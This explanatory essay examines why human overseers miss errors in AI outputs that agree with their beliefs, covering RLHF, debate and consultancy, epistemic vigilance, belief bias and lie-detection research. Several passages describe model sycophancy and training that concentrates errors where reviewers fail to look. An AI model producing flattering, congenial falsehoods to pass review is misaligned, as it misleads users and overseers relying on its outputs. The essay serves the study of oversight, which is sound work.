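# Why agreement evades human scrutiny, and what that means for the oversight of AI outputs

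## What the question is, and how people oversee AI models

In human oversight of AI, people judge what a model produces, and developers use those judgements to train the model, correct it or decide whether to approve its work. An overseer is anyone whose judgement is used in one of these ways, such as a paid rater, the judge of a debate between two models, or an engineer reviewing code that a model wrote. Oversight works only as far as overseers notice errors. People tend to test a claim when something about it seems off, and a claim that fits what they already believe seldom seems off. An output is congenial if it matches what the overseer believes or wants to be true, whether or not it is correct. The question is whether overseers miss more errors in congenial outputs than in others, and if so, why.

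Suppose a rater believes that the police will not accept a missing-person report until 24 hours have passed. This belief is common, but police in Britain and the United States have no such rule. The rater sees a question from a worried parent and two answers from a model. Answer A advises the parent to wait until tomorrow, since most missing people come home by themselves. Answer B says that there is no waiting period and that the parent should call now. To this rater, A seems like sensible advice, while B contradicts something they think they know. If the rater checks either answer, it will be B. Seeing the answers side by side at least shows the rater that they conflict. Nothing would prompt a rater who saw only A to look anything up.

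| | The output is correct | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial | The overseer accepts it, rightly, with or without a check | Nothing prompts a check, and the error may pass |
| Not congenial | Surprise prompts a check, though a hasty overseer may reject a true answer | Surprise prompts a check, which may well expose the error |

The question concerns congenial outputs that are wrong, which look to the overseer just like congenial outputs that are correct. The relevant measure is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that an overseer recognises as wrong, and the relevant comparison is between the entries in the right-hand column. A study that counts only how often people accept congenial claims cannot settle the question, because it mixes true claims with false ones.

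*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) is a qualitative study of how people cope with false answers from chatbots. 38% of participants said they always verify answers, 51% said they verify selectively and 11% said they never do. One selective checker explained, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Others considered the stakes, checking answers for a university essay but not for trivia. These are self-reports of ordinary use, so they don't show how many errors people miss by checking selectively.

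### How human judgement enters training and review

The best-known route from human judgement into a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use people's choices as a stand-in, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard steps. A model that has already learned from text generates candidate outputs for a prompt. Raters compare them in pairs and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each output a score $r$, so that the scores predict the raters' choices:

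$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher. In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to produce outputs with high scores.

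This formula has no term for truth, which affects the scores only through raters' choices. One rater's mistake about missing-person reports has little effect, but if most raters prefer answer A, the fit gives answers like A higher scores and training makes them more frequent.

Anthropic trained the reward model behind Claude 2 on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). People are still involved. In the September 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

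All this assumes that a rater can recognise a good output. The assumption weakens as models improve, because a rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run, let alone whether it does something harmful. Scalable oversight is the name for methods meant to let people judge correctly the work of models more capable than they are. Later sections draw on a few of them:

- In debate, two AI debaters argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The method relies on true arguments having a systematic advantage when an opponent is looking for holes in them.
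- In consultancy, which researchers use mainly as a comparison for debate, one AI argues for a single answer that the experimenters assign. They usually make it the right answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%.
- In open consultancy the AI chooses its own side. A judge who always agrees is then right exactly as often as the AI is, which can be hard to beat.
- In assisted review the overseer has help from another AI, which may criticise the output or suggest what to look up.

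Ideally, the judge of a debate would start neutral and not know which answer the model favours. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, doubt that this will often happen in practice. Evaluators already have beliefs about most questions, and many will see the model's answer before or while they judge it.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives another reason why stronger models are harder to judge. It considers a case in which AI agents do safety research and people review it. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they overlook, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. The paper adds that AI errors may not resemble human ones, that people may be unable to evaluate some arguments, and that models with shared weights and data may make the same mistakes. If congenial errors are among those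 reviewers overlook, training would favour them too. But the paper's argument is about overlooked mistakes in general, and experiments are needed to test whether overseers overlook congenial errors more than others.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, treats this family of problems as open. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda has a heading for "systematic human error", and lists raters' idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources. In the case AISI considers, the model knows more about the task than the raters do, but someone could in principle establish the quality of its outputs, even if it is not apparent at once. The raters may have help from weaker AI systems, and developers use the resulting judgements to align the model. AISI asks how to design this process so that the model still ends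 up producing good outputs. Its sub-questions, which build on a 2019 essay by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell on why AI safety needs social scientists, include whether more time to reflect helps, and whether raters ignore an AI assistant or follow it slavishly.

If raters err independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large group will nearly always be right. But if their errors are systematic because most of them hold the same misconception, adding raters only makes the wrong result look firmer. AISI's agenda lists pooling judgements as one remedy to test, and congenial errors are a hard case for it because raters often share the same misconceptions.

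The Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, invites applications on this agenda. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the institute and elsewhere name five bottlenecks in human supervision, including biased judgement and the difficulty of verifying work that exceeds one's expertise. In a 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, they ask what human feedback signals measure and observe that researchers have rarely applied the large literature on biased judgement to ratings of open-ended text.

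### Three explanations of a missed error

Suppose overseers do miss more errors in congenial outputs. Any of the following could be the reason, alone or in combination.

- (a) Less scrutiny: the overseer puts less effort into testing a congenial output, with less time, fewer searches, fewer questions or fewer counter-arguments.
- (b) A lower bar: the overseer examines congenial and uncongenial outputs equally, then accepts the congenial one on weaker evidence.
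- (c) Correct use of a good prior belief: the overseer is usually right about such questions, and so has reason to count agreement in an output's favour. Occasionally the belief is false and an error gets through, but the overseer makes fewer mistakes in total.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception and memory, helps separate sensitivity from response bias. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains that each item has some strength of evidence. True items have stronger evidence on average than false ones, but the two distributions overlap. A person answers "true" when the strength exceeds an internal threshold. Sensitivity depends on how far apart the distributions are, while response bias depends on the threshold, which can change without affecting sensitivity.

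In an invented example, wrong outputs average 0 and correct ones average 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the bar is halfway between them at 1. The overseer catches 84% of wrong outputs and accepts 84% of correct ones. If the bar drops to 0.5, as in (b), the overseer catches only 69% of wrong outputs but accepts 93% of correct ones. Under (a), a hasty reading can instead blur the evidence, so that correct outputs average only 1. With the bar still halfway, now at 0.5, the overseer again catches 69% of wrong outputs but accepts only 69% of correct ones. Because the detection rate is the same in both cases, researchers could not distinguish them with an experiment that includes only wrong outputs.

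Even the right data can mislead an analyst who compares acceptance rates by subtracting percentages. When the overseer moves from the original bar to the lower one, the gap in acceptance between correct and wrong outputs shrinks from 68 points to 62. The overseer seems to have become worse at telling them apart, but sensitivity is the same. Decades of findings on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, may reflect this type of error. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) recounts how an earlier signal detection analysis challenged every existing theory of the effect on these grounds.

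*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports that haste made participants worse at distinguishing true news headlines from false ones. Whether a headline matched their ideology had no credible effect on that ability. But participants were more willing to call a matching headline true, so they did better on congenial true headlines and worse on congenial false ones. That is the pattern to expect from (b) or (c).

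However, less scrutiny need not blur an overseer's judgment, because the overseer may simply skip the check and accept the output. Someone who checks half of the congenial outputs at the original standard and accepts the rest unchecked catches 42% of the wrong ones and accepts 92% of the correct ones, which at first glance looks like the result of a lower standard. Better evidence for (a) would therefore come from recording effort directly, then running an experiment that makes overseers spend equal effort on congenial and uncongenial outputs. If the difference in detection rates disappears, effort was the cause. If it persists, the cause is (b) or (c).

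Telling (b) from (c) is harder, because a good prior belief also lowers the bar, as it should. Suppose that congenial outputs are correct four times in five. With the original numbers, the bar that minimises mistakes is then about 0.3 (the midpoint of 1, less half the natural logarithm of 4). An overseer who uses this bar catches only 62% of wrong congenial outputs, but misjudges only 11% of all congenial outputs, compared with 16% when the bar is at 1. A low detection rate therefore does not prove bias. We also need to know how often the overseer's beliefs on such questions are right. If they are right half the time and the overseer still sets the bar at 0.3, the low detection rate is a case of (b).

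Researchers on political reasoning have met the same difficulty. *Reasoning about climate change* points out that a person who receives evidence against a well-founded belief may reasonably conclude that the source is unreliable. An effect that disappears after controlling for prior beliefs is therefore not positive evidence of motivated reasoning. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) compares how far people move their beliefs with how far an unbiased Bayesian would. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses the order of information instead. The order in which facts arrive does not change a Bayesian's final belief, so if it changes a person's, something besides sound updating is affecting that belief. The same test would suit overseers, with some shown the evidence before the model's conclusion and others shown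 the conclusion first.

(a) does not exclude (c) either. In the model of *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024), a fully rational person will generally pay more for further information after evidence that contradicts a belief than after evidence that confirms it. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, study users who check an answer more often the further it is from what they expected. They note that this is not necessarily rational but can be, for example when a user is blamed for an error only if the answer led her away from the status quo. A record of less effort therefore shows that (a) occurred, but not whether the overseer was right to save the effort.

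### Whose belief the output agrees with

In the missing-person case the rater holds the mistaken belief, but often someone else does. Sharma and colleagues built a test from 266 misconceptions, each stated by a user in the prompt. Crowd-workers without internet access chose between a response that convincingly agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions. Some may have shared them, but the results don't separate those who did from those who didn't. The experiment measures how well independent people distinguish a persuasive falsehood from the truth. That is important for RLHF, but it is a different question from whether people overlook errors that match their own views. The same distinction applies to research on sycophancy, which is when a model endorses a user's view that needed correcting. A sycophantic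 output is congenial to the user, but it is congenial to the overseer only if the overseer agrees with the user or is the user, as when someone clicks a thumbs-up in a chat.

An overseer who defers to machines can miss the same error without agreeing with the answer beforehand. Recchia and colleagues distinguish confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and overlook what contradicts it. When a wrong answer conflicts with the overseer's beliefs, automation bias predicts that the overseer will accept it, while confirmation bias predicts resistance. But the two are hard to separate if the overseer already believes that the model is highly competent, perhaps because someone is paying to have it evaluated, since that belief supports nearly every answer the model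 gives. An experiment can separate them by asking overseers for their own answer first, and then telling some of them that the output came from a machine and others that it came from a person.

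## How people decide what to check: epistemic vigilance

Nobody has time to check everything they read, so people need a way to pick out the claims worth checking. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from other people. Their argument starts from a conflict of interest between listeners, who want true and relevant information, and speakers, who want to produce some effect on the listener. A falsehood may produce that effect as well as the truth. If listeners had no defence, the harm from deception could cancel out what they gain from listening. Yet people communicate constantly, which suggests that they calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to benefit on average.

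This kind of vigilance is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also monitor where the strangers are going, mostly without noticing, and become more alert when the situation requires it. Oversight depends on which features of a message make a reader more alert.

### From understanding a message to accepting it

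On this account, people interpret a message as if they were going to accept it. Suppose Andy thinks that Joan is an underpaid junior academic. When he hears that she is to bring champagne to a dinner, he objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. Andy takes Barbara to mean that Joan can easily afford champagne. The reading that best fits his beliefs is that Joan has some money, as most people do, but that would hardly be worth saying. He has understood Barbara's claim without yet believing it. Sperber and colleagues call this a tentative stance of trust, which leads to acceptance only if vigilance "does not come up with reasons to doubt".

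Reasons to trust or doubt a claim can come from its source. A reliable informant knows the subject and intends to share that knowledge honestly. Both conditions depend on the circumstances. Joan, for example, may be a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging each case takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions. In one experiment the paper describes, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second rated its trustworthiness much as others did with unlimited time. People are also poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. An AI model has no face, so an overseer has to go by its reputation or its record. Similarly, the paper notes that people use Google's rankings because they have worked before, though few users know how Google produces them.

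Reasons to doubt can also come from the content. Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. But understanding a message already brings a few related beliefs to mind, and comparing the claim with those costs little extra. The new information may combine with them to yield further conclusions, make the person more or less sure of them, or contradict them. If there is a contradiction, what happens next depends on how much the person trusts the source and how firmly they hold the belief:

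- If the source seems unreliable, the person rejects the claim, as with a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner.
- If the source has authority and the belief is weak, the person corrects the belief. Someone who took Gil to be in his early twenties gives way when Gil says he is 29.
- If the person is confident of both, one has to yield, and it may not be obvious which. Someone believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom they trust, mentions that he is only 22. Choosing between them typically takes a conscious decision.

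People should therefore think hardest when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief. Without checking, an overseer who doesn't trust a model can dismiss an answer that contradicts them, and one with no firm view can adopt it. So disagreement doesn't reliably prompt people to check. For example, the rater in the missing-person case might reject the correct answer B without looking anything up.

### Where a congenial error gets through

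Sperber and colleagues write that inconsistencies "trigger a procedure wholly dedicated to such assessment". A rater who believes in the 24-hour rule finds no inconsistency in answer A, which advises waiting, so nothing triggers the procedure. Reading the answer may even leave the rater surer of the rule, since new information can also strengthen a belief.

Sperber and colleagues (2010) discuss how people resolve conflicts between a message and their beliefs. Their theory implies that a false message would pass if it caused no such conflict, but they don't say so outright. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) come closer to saying it in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, where they propose that people who agree with a conclusion tend to evaluate the argument for it only superficially, whoever made it. Hugo Mercier is an author of both papers.

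A reader who distrusts the model may still doubt a welcome answer, but the source seems to matter less when the reader is already sure. *When does source information help?* (2020) describes an experiment in which people judged statements from more and less competent sources. They were more likely to rate a statement true if its source was competent, but the effect was much larger for uncertain statements than for those they could recognise as true or false. If the same holds for misconceptions, warning raters that a model is unreliable would help least with the errors they most firmly believe.

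The comparison with existing beliefs is also narrow, because it uses only the beliefs that come to mind during reading. An overseer may know something that would expose an error but not think of it. In another of the 2010 paper's examples, Andy remarks that Steve has been visiting New York a lot and doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, but sees no connection until Barbara suggests one. The rater might likewise know of a news story about a police search that began within hours of a disappearance, but nothing in answer A is likely to bring it to mind.

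Mercier has since developed the theory under the name open vigilance. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), Mercier argues that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless they trust the source or hear good arguments, and that this explains why propaganda and advertising nearly always fail. One check is for plausibility, meaning fit with what a person already believes. Mercier thinks people err more by rejecting good information, such as the evidence for vaccines, than by accepting bad information. *Are People Easily Duped by Disinformation?* (2023) says that, according to the theory, people are conservative by default, and notes that the evidence for the theory is largely indirect.

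Conservatism protects people only from messages that conflict with their beliefs. Mercier grants that plausibility is a poor guide when people's intuitions are wrong. Someone with nothing else to go on would readily believe that they were standing on a flat surface rather than a globe. Open vigilance therefore predicts that an overseer with a false belief will reject the right answer and accept a wrong one that fits the belief. When the overseer compares the two answers, both errors favour the wrong one.

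### Do people believe first and check later?

A rival view is that people believe an idea as part of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, take this view from Spinoza. Descartes had held that people can consider an idea neutrally before judging it true or false. Gilbert and colleagues compare the mind to a library that tags its fiction and leaves its nonfiction untagged, so a new novel looks like nonfiction until the librarian tags it. On this view, interrupting people while they process a statement should make them mistake false statements for true ones, but not true ones for false.

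In their best-known experiment, 35 students thought they were learning vocabulary from Hopi, a Native American language. A screen showed them statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", in which the first noun was invented, usually followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just after that word, and the students had to press a button as quickly as possible. Later they had to identify which statements were true. Without the interruption, they were correct on 55% of both true and false statements. With it, they were correct on 58% of the true statements but only 35% of the false ones. They mistook more of the statements they had never seen for false ones (8%) than for true ones (3%), so they were not simply guessing "true" when in doubt. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993) found the same effect in judgements that appeared to have consequences. Distraction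 led people to believe false information about a criminal defendant, which influenced the sentences they recommended.

Gilbert and colleagues deliberately chose nonsense statements so that students would go by the words "true" and "false" instead of their own knowledge. Nobody has beliefs about twyrins, so the result may not apply to claims that people can compare with what they already believe. If it did, a hurried overseer would accept errors that contradict their beliefs about as readily as errors that fit them, and haste would matter more than agreement.

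*Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) identified another problem. Someone who learns that a twyrin is not a doctor still doesn't know what a twyrin is, so they can hardly remember this except as the original claim plus a label marking it false. Learning that someone does not own a television is informative, because such people are unusual. Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students photographs of people with statements about them, labelled true or false, and interrupted some trials with a tone. The interruptions made students worse at remembering that statements were false, but only when learning that a statement was false was uninformative, as with "this person drinks tea for breakfast".

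In their second experiment, 16 students read a statement and then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. For example, the word "optimist" might follow a statement that someone expects things to turn out for the best. Students recognised such words in an average of 626 milliseconds if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false and 698 if they did not know yet. If they had automatically believed what they read, they should have responded as quickly after unverified statements as after true ones.

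In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) repeated the interruption experiment with 36 students, using statements about which people do have beliefs. When false statements concerned things about which people had only weak beliefs, such as "Toothpaste contains sulphur", interruption reduced later accuracy from 55% to 45%. When people firmly disbelieved the statements, such as "Soft soap is edible", accuracy fell only from 83% to 79%, which was not statistically significant. Another 38 students, who saw only statements about which people had strong beliefs, scored 82% with and without interruption. It made no difference whether they were trying to remember which statements were true or just to memorise them.

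Two more experiments tested whether people check if a statement is true even when truth is irrelevant to their task. Participants read short sentences one word at a time and judged whether a particular word was spelled correctly. When the last word was spelled correctly, they took 893 milliseconds to answer "yes" if it made the sentence false and 744 if it made the sentence true. With faster presentation, participants reading true sentences also took longer to report a misspelling (758 milliseconds) than to confirm a correct spelling (697). Richter and colleagues infer that people automatically tend to reject information that fails a quick comparison with their knowledge, and to accept information that passes.

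The automatic acceptance would let through an error that fits the reader's beliefs. However, the experiments used only firm, correct beliefs, so they could not show what happens when a belief is false. Presumably people compare a sentence with what they believe, true or false, so a reader who thought soft soap was edible would be primed to say "yes" on reading that it is.

Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, come closer to that case. They repeated the Hopi experiment with plausible and implausible propositions about the real world. Participants mistook false propositions for true more often than the reverse when the propositions were plausible, as Gilbert's account predicts, but the pattern reversed when they were implausible. *Plausibility matters* (2022), by the same team, points out that people can assign some plausibility to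 most claims, even new ones. Participants who had forgotten whether a proposition was true may have guessed from its plausibility, which is often sensible, so the reversal need not mean that they had checked the plausible claims less carefully.

Richter and colleagues limit Gilbert's model to cases where people lack strong relevant knowledge, as when lay people read medical information, but do not think they have refuted it. Sperber and colleagues object more broadly that if people examined claims only when circumstances called for it, they would already need vigilance to recognise those circumstances. They suggest that people may understand a message and assess its trustworthiness at the same time. The dispute continues in philosophy, where *Belief* argues against reducing belief to vigilance and describes people as remarkably gullible, though able to reject implausible claims.

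The dispute makes little difference for congenial errors, since under either theory people accept them unless something else prompts a check. It matters more when overseers judge work outside their expertise. If Gilbert is right about such cases, hurried overseers will accept many errors about which they have no prior opinion, and may misremember as true some claims they learned were false.

### Testing people on their own arguments

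Vigilance also shapes how people argue. Sperber and colleagues suggest that reasoning evolved largely to help speakers convince wary listeners and to help listeners judge the arguments they hear. If so, people should be lenient with their own arguments and strict with their opponents'. A speaker can open with a weak argument because the other person will point out what is wrong with it. This prediction is hard to test because different people's arguments also differ in quality. Trouche and colleagues solved this by tricking participants into judging their own arguments as if they were someone else's.

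In the first experiment, 237 online participants solved five short logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their answer and an answer and argument supposedly from another participant. They could then change their answer. On the fourth problem, the reminder was false, and the answer and argument attributed to someone else were really the participant's own. Participants who had been wrong read that they had given the correct answer, while those who had been correct read that they had given the most common wrong one.

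Among participants who did not notice, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they had supposedly given. They rejected 66% of arguments for wrong answers but only 41% of those for correct ones, so the share with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

The second experiment, with 174 participants, added a stage in which they gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem before writing an argument for it. They could change the answer as they wrote. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, writing an argument did not help participants weed out mistakes. They changed 13% of their correct answers and 17% of their wrong ones, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers then presented participants' own arguments to them as someone else's. Those who didn't notice rejected 58% of the arguments, including 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for correct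 ones. Seeing the problem again is unlikely to explain why they now rejected more wrong answers than correct ones, because they had shown no such improvement on their second look at the problem, when they wrote their arguments.

When the researchers described the trick afterwards, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had noticed it, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Neuroskeptic (2015), a blogger for Discover magazine, observes that the excluded participants tended to have done well on the problems, and suggests that some of the others were not paying much attention. The second experiment gives this some support, since 61% of those who had answered correctly said they had noticed, compared with 30% of those who had answered incorrectly. The exclusions were probably too broad, because in the first experiment only 32% of the people who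 said they had noticed could identify the altered problem. Inattention would explain why people failed to recognise their own words, but not so easily why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Still, the results come from about half of the participants, who may have been less sure of their answers to begin with.

The design has two other limitations. First, the false reminder gave participants who had been wrong the correct answer to defend, so they may have rejected their old argument because the new answer looked better. Second, the researchers inferred laziness from which arguments people rejected and didn't measure how much effort people put into judging them. Some of the difference might instead come from a lower bar for one's own arguments, in the sense used in the previous section.

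### Whose argument is an AI's agreement?

The disguise presented the argument as someone else's and made the participant disagree with its conclusion. An AI output that repeats an overseer's view also comes from someone else, but the overseer agrees with it. If people go easy on their own arguments because they made them, the overseer should be as critical of an agreeing AI as of any stranger. But if agreement is the reason, the overseer will read the AI's argument about as leniently as their own.

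Trouche and colleagues expect agreement to be what matters, but their experiments didn't test it separately, for example by showing participants a stranger's argument for the answer they had really given. For that case, they rely on studies of belief bias, in which people who agreed with a conclusion accepted more arguments and seemed worse at telling valid ones from invalid ones. As the previous section explained, people may have seemed worse at this because the studies compared acceptance rates by subtraction.

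Some evidence suggests that the source of an argument affects how people judge it less than one might think. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing affects how much effort people put into understanding an argument, but that people who put in equal effort will reach similar verdicts whoever the speaker is. When researchers presented equally strong arguments from highly trusted or highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to change how people evaluated them. So knowing that an argument came from a machine may not by itself make an overseer stricter, although the test varied trust in the source and not agreement with the conclusion.

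The theory gives another reason to worry about an AI that agrees. According to Sperber and colleagues, people's habit of arguing for their own side can be an efficient division of labour if others who disagree also want the right answer and examine the arguments carefully. Without dissent, they expect people to become overconfident and hold more extreme beliefs, as in discussion groups whose members all think alike. An overseer who reads an AI's argument for something they already believe is in a similar position.

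People can also mistake another position for their own. Trouche and colleagues took their method from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. They describe a 2012 experiment in which participants rated their agreement with moral statements and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and then argued in detail for the opposite of what they had first said. Similarly, if a model restates an overseer's position slightly wrong before building on it, and the overseer doesn't notice, they may end up defending the model's mistake as their own opinion.

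## Why false statements pass: truth bias and the limits of lie detection

Psychologists have measured for decades how often people notice false statements, mostly by asking them to tell lies from truths. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished reports covering 24,483 judges. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages from strangers, each about 52 seconds long. The judges had to decide on the spot, without training or a lie detector. On average they classified 54% of messages correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. Where the reports gave separate figures, judges correctly identified 61.3% of truths but only 47.6% of lies.

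The gap between those two figures comes from truth bias, the tendency to judge messages true more often than the evidence in them warrants. Judges called 57% of messages true, although in most experiments exactly half were. Someone who ignored the messages and said "true" at random 57% of the time would be right about 57% of the truths and 43% of the lies. The real judges' ability to tell lies from truths raised each figure by only four or five points.

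In terms of signal detection theory, the judges had a low threshold for believing a statement and very little ability to tell lies from truths. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they would have caught about 54% of the lies if their threshold had been halfway between lies and truths. Removing truth bias would therefore help, but the judges would still miss nearly half of the lies.

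Bond and DePaulo also found that groups of judges who caught more lies tended to misjudge more truths (a correlation of −0.53). They conclude that results differ between studies mainly because some judges are more suspicious than others, and much less because some are more discerning. Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that deliberately making people suspicious makes them better at judging lies and worse at judging truths, and that the two effects roughly cancel out. If this holds for AI outputs, overseers told to be more suspicious would catch more errors but also reject more good work.

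### How a good accuracy score can hide missed errors

Researchers call the difference between accuracy on truths and accuracy on lies the veracity effect. It means that a judge's overall score depends on how many of the messages are true. Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine, both communication researchers, expressed this as a formula, which Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes in words:

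$$\text{accuracy} = (\text{share true} \times \text{accuracy on truths}) + (\text{share false} \times \text{accuracy on lies})$$

With Bond and DePaulo's figures, overall accuracy is 54.4% if half of the messages are false. If only one in twenty is false, it is (0.95 × 61.3%) + (0.05 × 47.6%), or about 61%. The judges are just as likely to miss a lie in both cases, even though the higher accuracy makes them look better at detecting lies.

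| | Half of the messages are false | One in twenty is false |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 61% |
| Detection rate | 48% | 48% |
| Share of "false" verdicts that are right | 55% | 6% |
| Accuracy of someone who believes everything | 50% | 95% |

The same thing could happen to a developer who measures raters only by how often their verdicts are correct. As the model improves, the score rises, even if the raters notice no more of the remaining errors. As the last row shows, when errors are rare, judges this weak would score far better by accepting everything, even though they would then detect no errors. A developer who rewarded raters for overall accuracy would therefore be rewarding them for accepting outputs without checking them.

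Levine, Clare and colleagues tested the formula in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants, reported in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of honest messages, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. Proponents of interpersonal deception theory dispute the reasoning behind the formula and hold that people do sense whether someone is being honest with them. *Base Rates, Deception Detection, and Deception Theory* replies to them.

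The calculation also assumes that people catch the same share of lies however rare lies are. But overseers who have learned that a model is nearly always right may accept its statements more readily, and so catch a smaller share of its errors as errors become rarer. In that case, 48% is too optimistic.

### What makes people suspicious

Levine explains truth bias with truth-default theory, in which people presume honesty, usually without considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion. He thinks this is good on the whole, because most communication is honest and constant doubt would make it inefficient. However, it also leaves people open to the occasional lie.

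If the theory is right, Bond and DePaulo's figures may overstate how often people catch lies in ordinary life, because asking someone to judge honesty is itself a trigger. Levine's favourite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in an experiment. The real participants almost never suspect anything, so their accuracy is "near zero, not 54%". The instructions given to an overseer could matter for the same reason. Asking a rater to mark any false statement at least raises the possibility of falsehood, while a rater who only has to choose the better of two answers may never think of it.

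*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and third-party warnings as examples of what can trigger suspicion, and notes that only strong triggers disrupt people's default of believing what they are told. An output that agrees with the overseer affects each trigger differently.

Agreement removes inconsistency more than other signs of error. It removes only the conflict between the answer and the rater's belief, though that conflict is the one most likely to have exposed the error. In the missing-person case, answer A fits the rater's belief, but it could still contradict itself, for example by advising the parent to wait and then explaining that the first hours of a search matter most. It could also conflict with something else the rater knows.

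A speaker may have a hidden goal even when the claim is welcome. Flatterers and salespeople, for example, have good reason to say what their listeners want to hear. But a speaker's motives can arouse suspicion only if the listener thinks about them, and a welcome claim gives the listener less reason to do so than an unwelcome one.

Warnings come from outside the message, so agreement does not remove them. Answer B is a warning to a rater who sees both answers. But people can still dismiss a warning. According to the 2025 paper's title, its participants wrongly rejected an AI's confident judgements that someone was lying.

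A rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, does not assume that people believe statements by default. *Lie–truth judgments*, by Levine and Street, compares the two theories. In the adaptive account, people weigh the information they have by how informative they think it is, roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes, and they reach "true" and "false" verdicts by the same process. If the message itself reveals little, they rely on what they know about such messages in general, and most messages are true.

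The two theories explain a missed error differently. Under truth-default theory, the overseer never thinks to test the output, which is (a), less scrutiny. Under the adaptive account, the overseer correctly uses a good prior belief, which is (c). The two are hard to tell apart from verdicts alone, because when 95% of messages are true and the evidence is as weak as in the lie detection experiments, a perfect Bayesian would believe almost every message, as would someone who had never considered the possibility of a lie.

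### Do people believe their own side more readily?

Truth-default theory holds that members of a group have a particularly strong truth default towards one another, as Clementson and Xie (2020) explain in *Effects of partisan bias on perceptions of evasion*. The theory therefore predicts that people will miss more lies from speakers on their own side. Few experiments bear on this prediction, and their results are mixed.

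In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann ran two preregistered experiments with 1,040 participants in total to test whether people are more reluctant to call political deception a lie when the deceiver belongs to their own party. They found only a weak effect. This is reassuring about fairness but less informative about detection, because participants were asked whether to call an intentional deception a lie. A partisan could judge such cases fairly and still fail to notice when their own party is deceiving them.

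In *Epistemic Vigilance: The Error Management of Source Memory and Belief*, Bergstrom (2012) had participants read statements attributed either to a best friend they had named or to other sources. They remembered the friend's statements differently, in a way consistent with a "support bias", but the four experiments only partly supported the hypothesis. Both this bias and the general truth bias disappeared when the statements were precautionary, which may mean that people are less trusting when a mistake could put them in danger.

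Both projects varied who was speaking but not whether the listener already believed the claim. In politics, people often agree with members of their own party, but a fellow member can say something unwelcome and an opponent can say something agreeable. The distinction matters for AI outputs because a model can confirm an overseer's belief without being a friend or a member of their party. A direct test would play the same lies, told by the same unknown speaker, to people who already believed them and people who didn't, and compare detection rates.

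### What laboratory lies leave out

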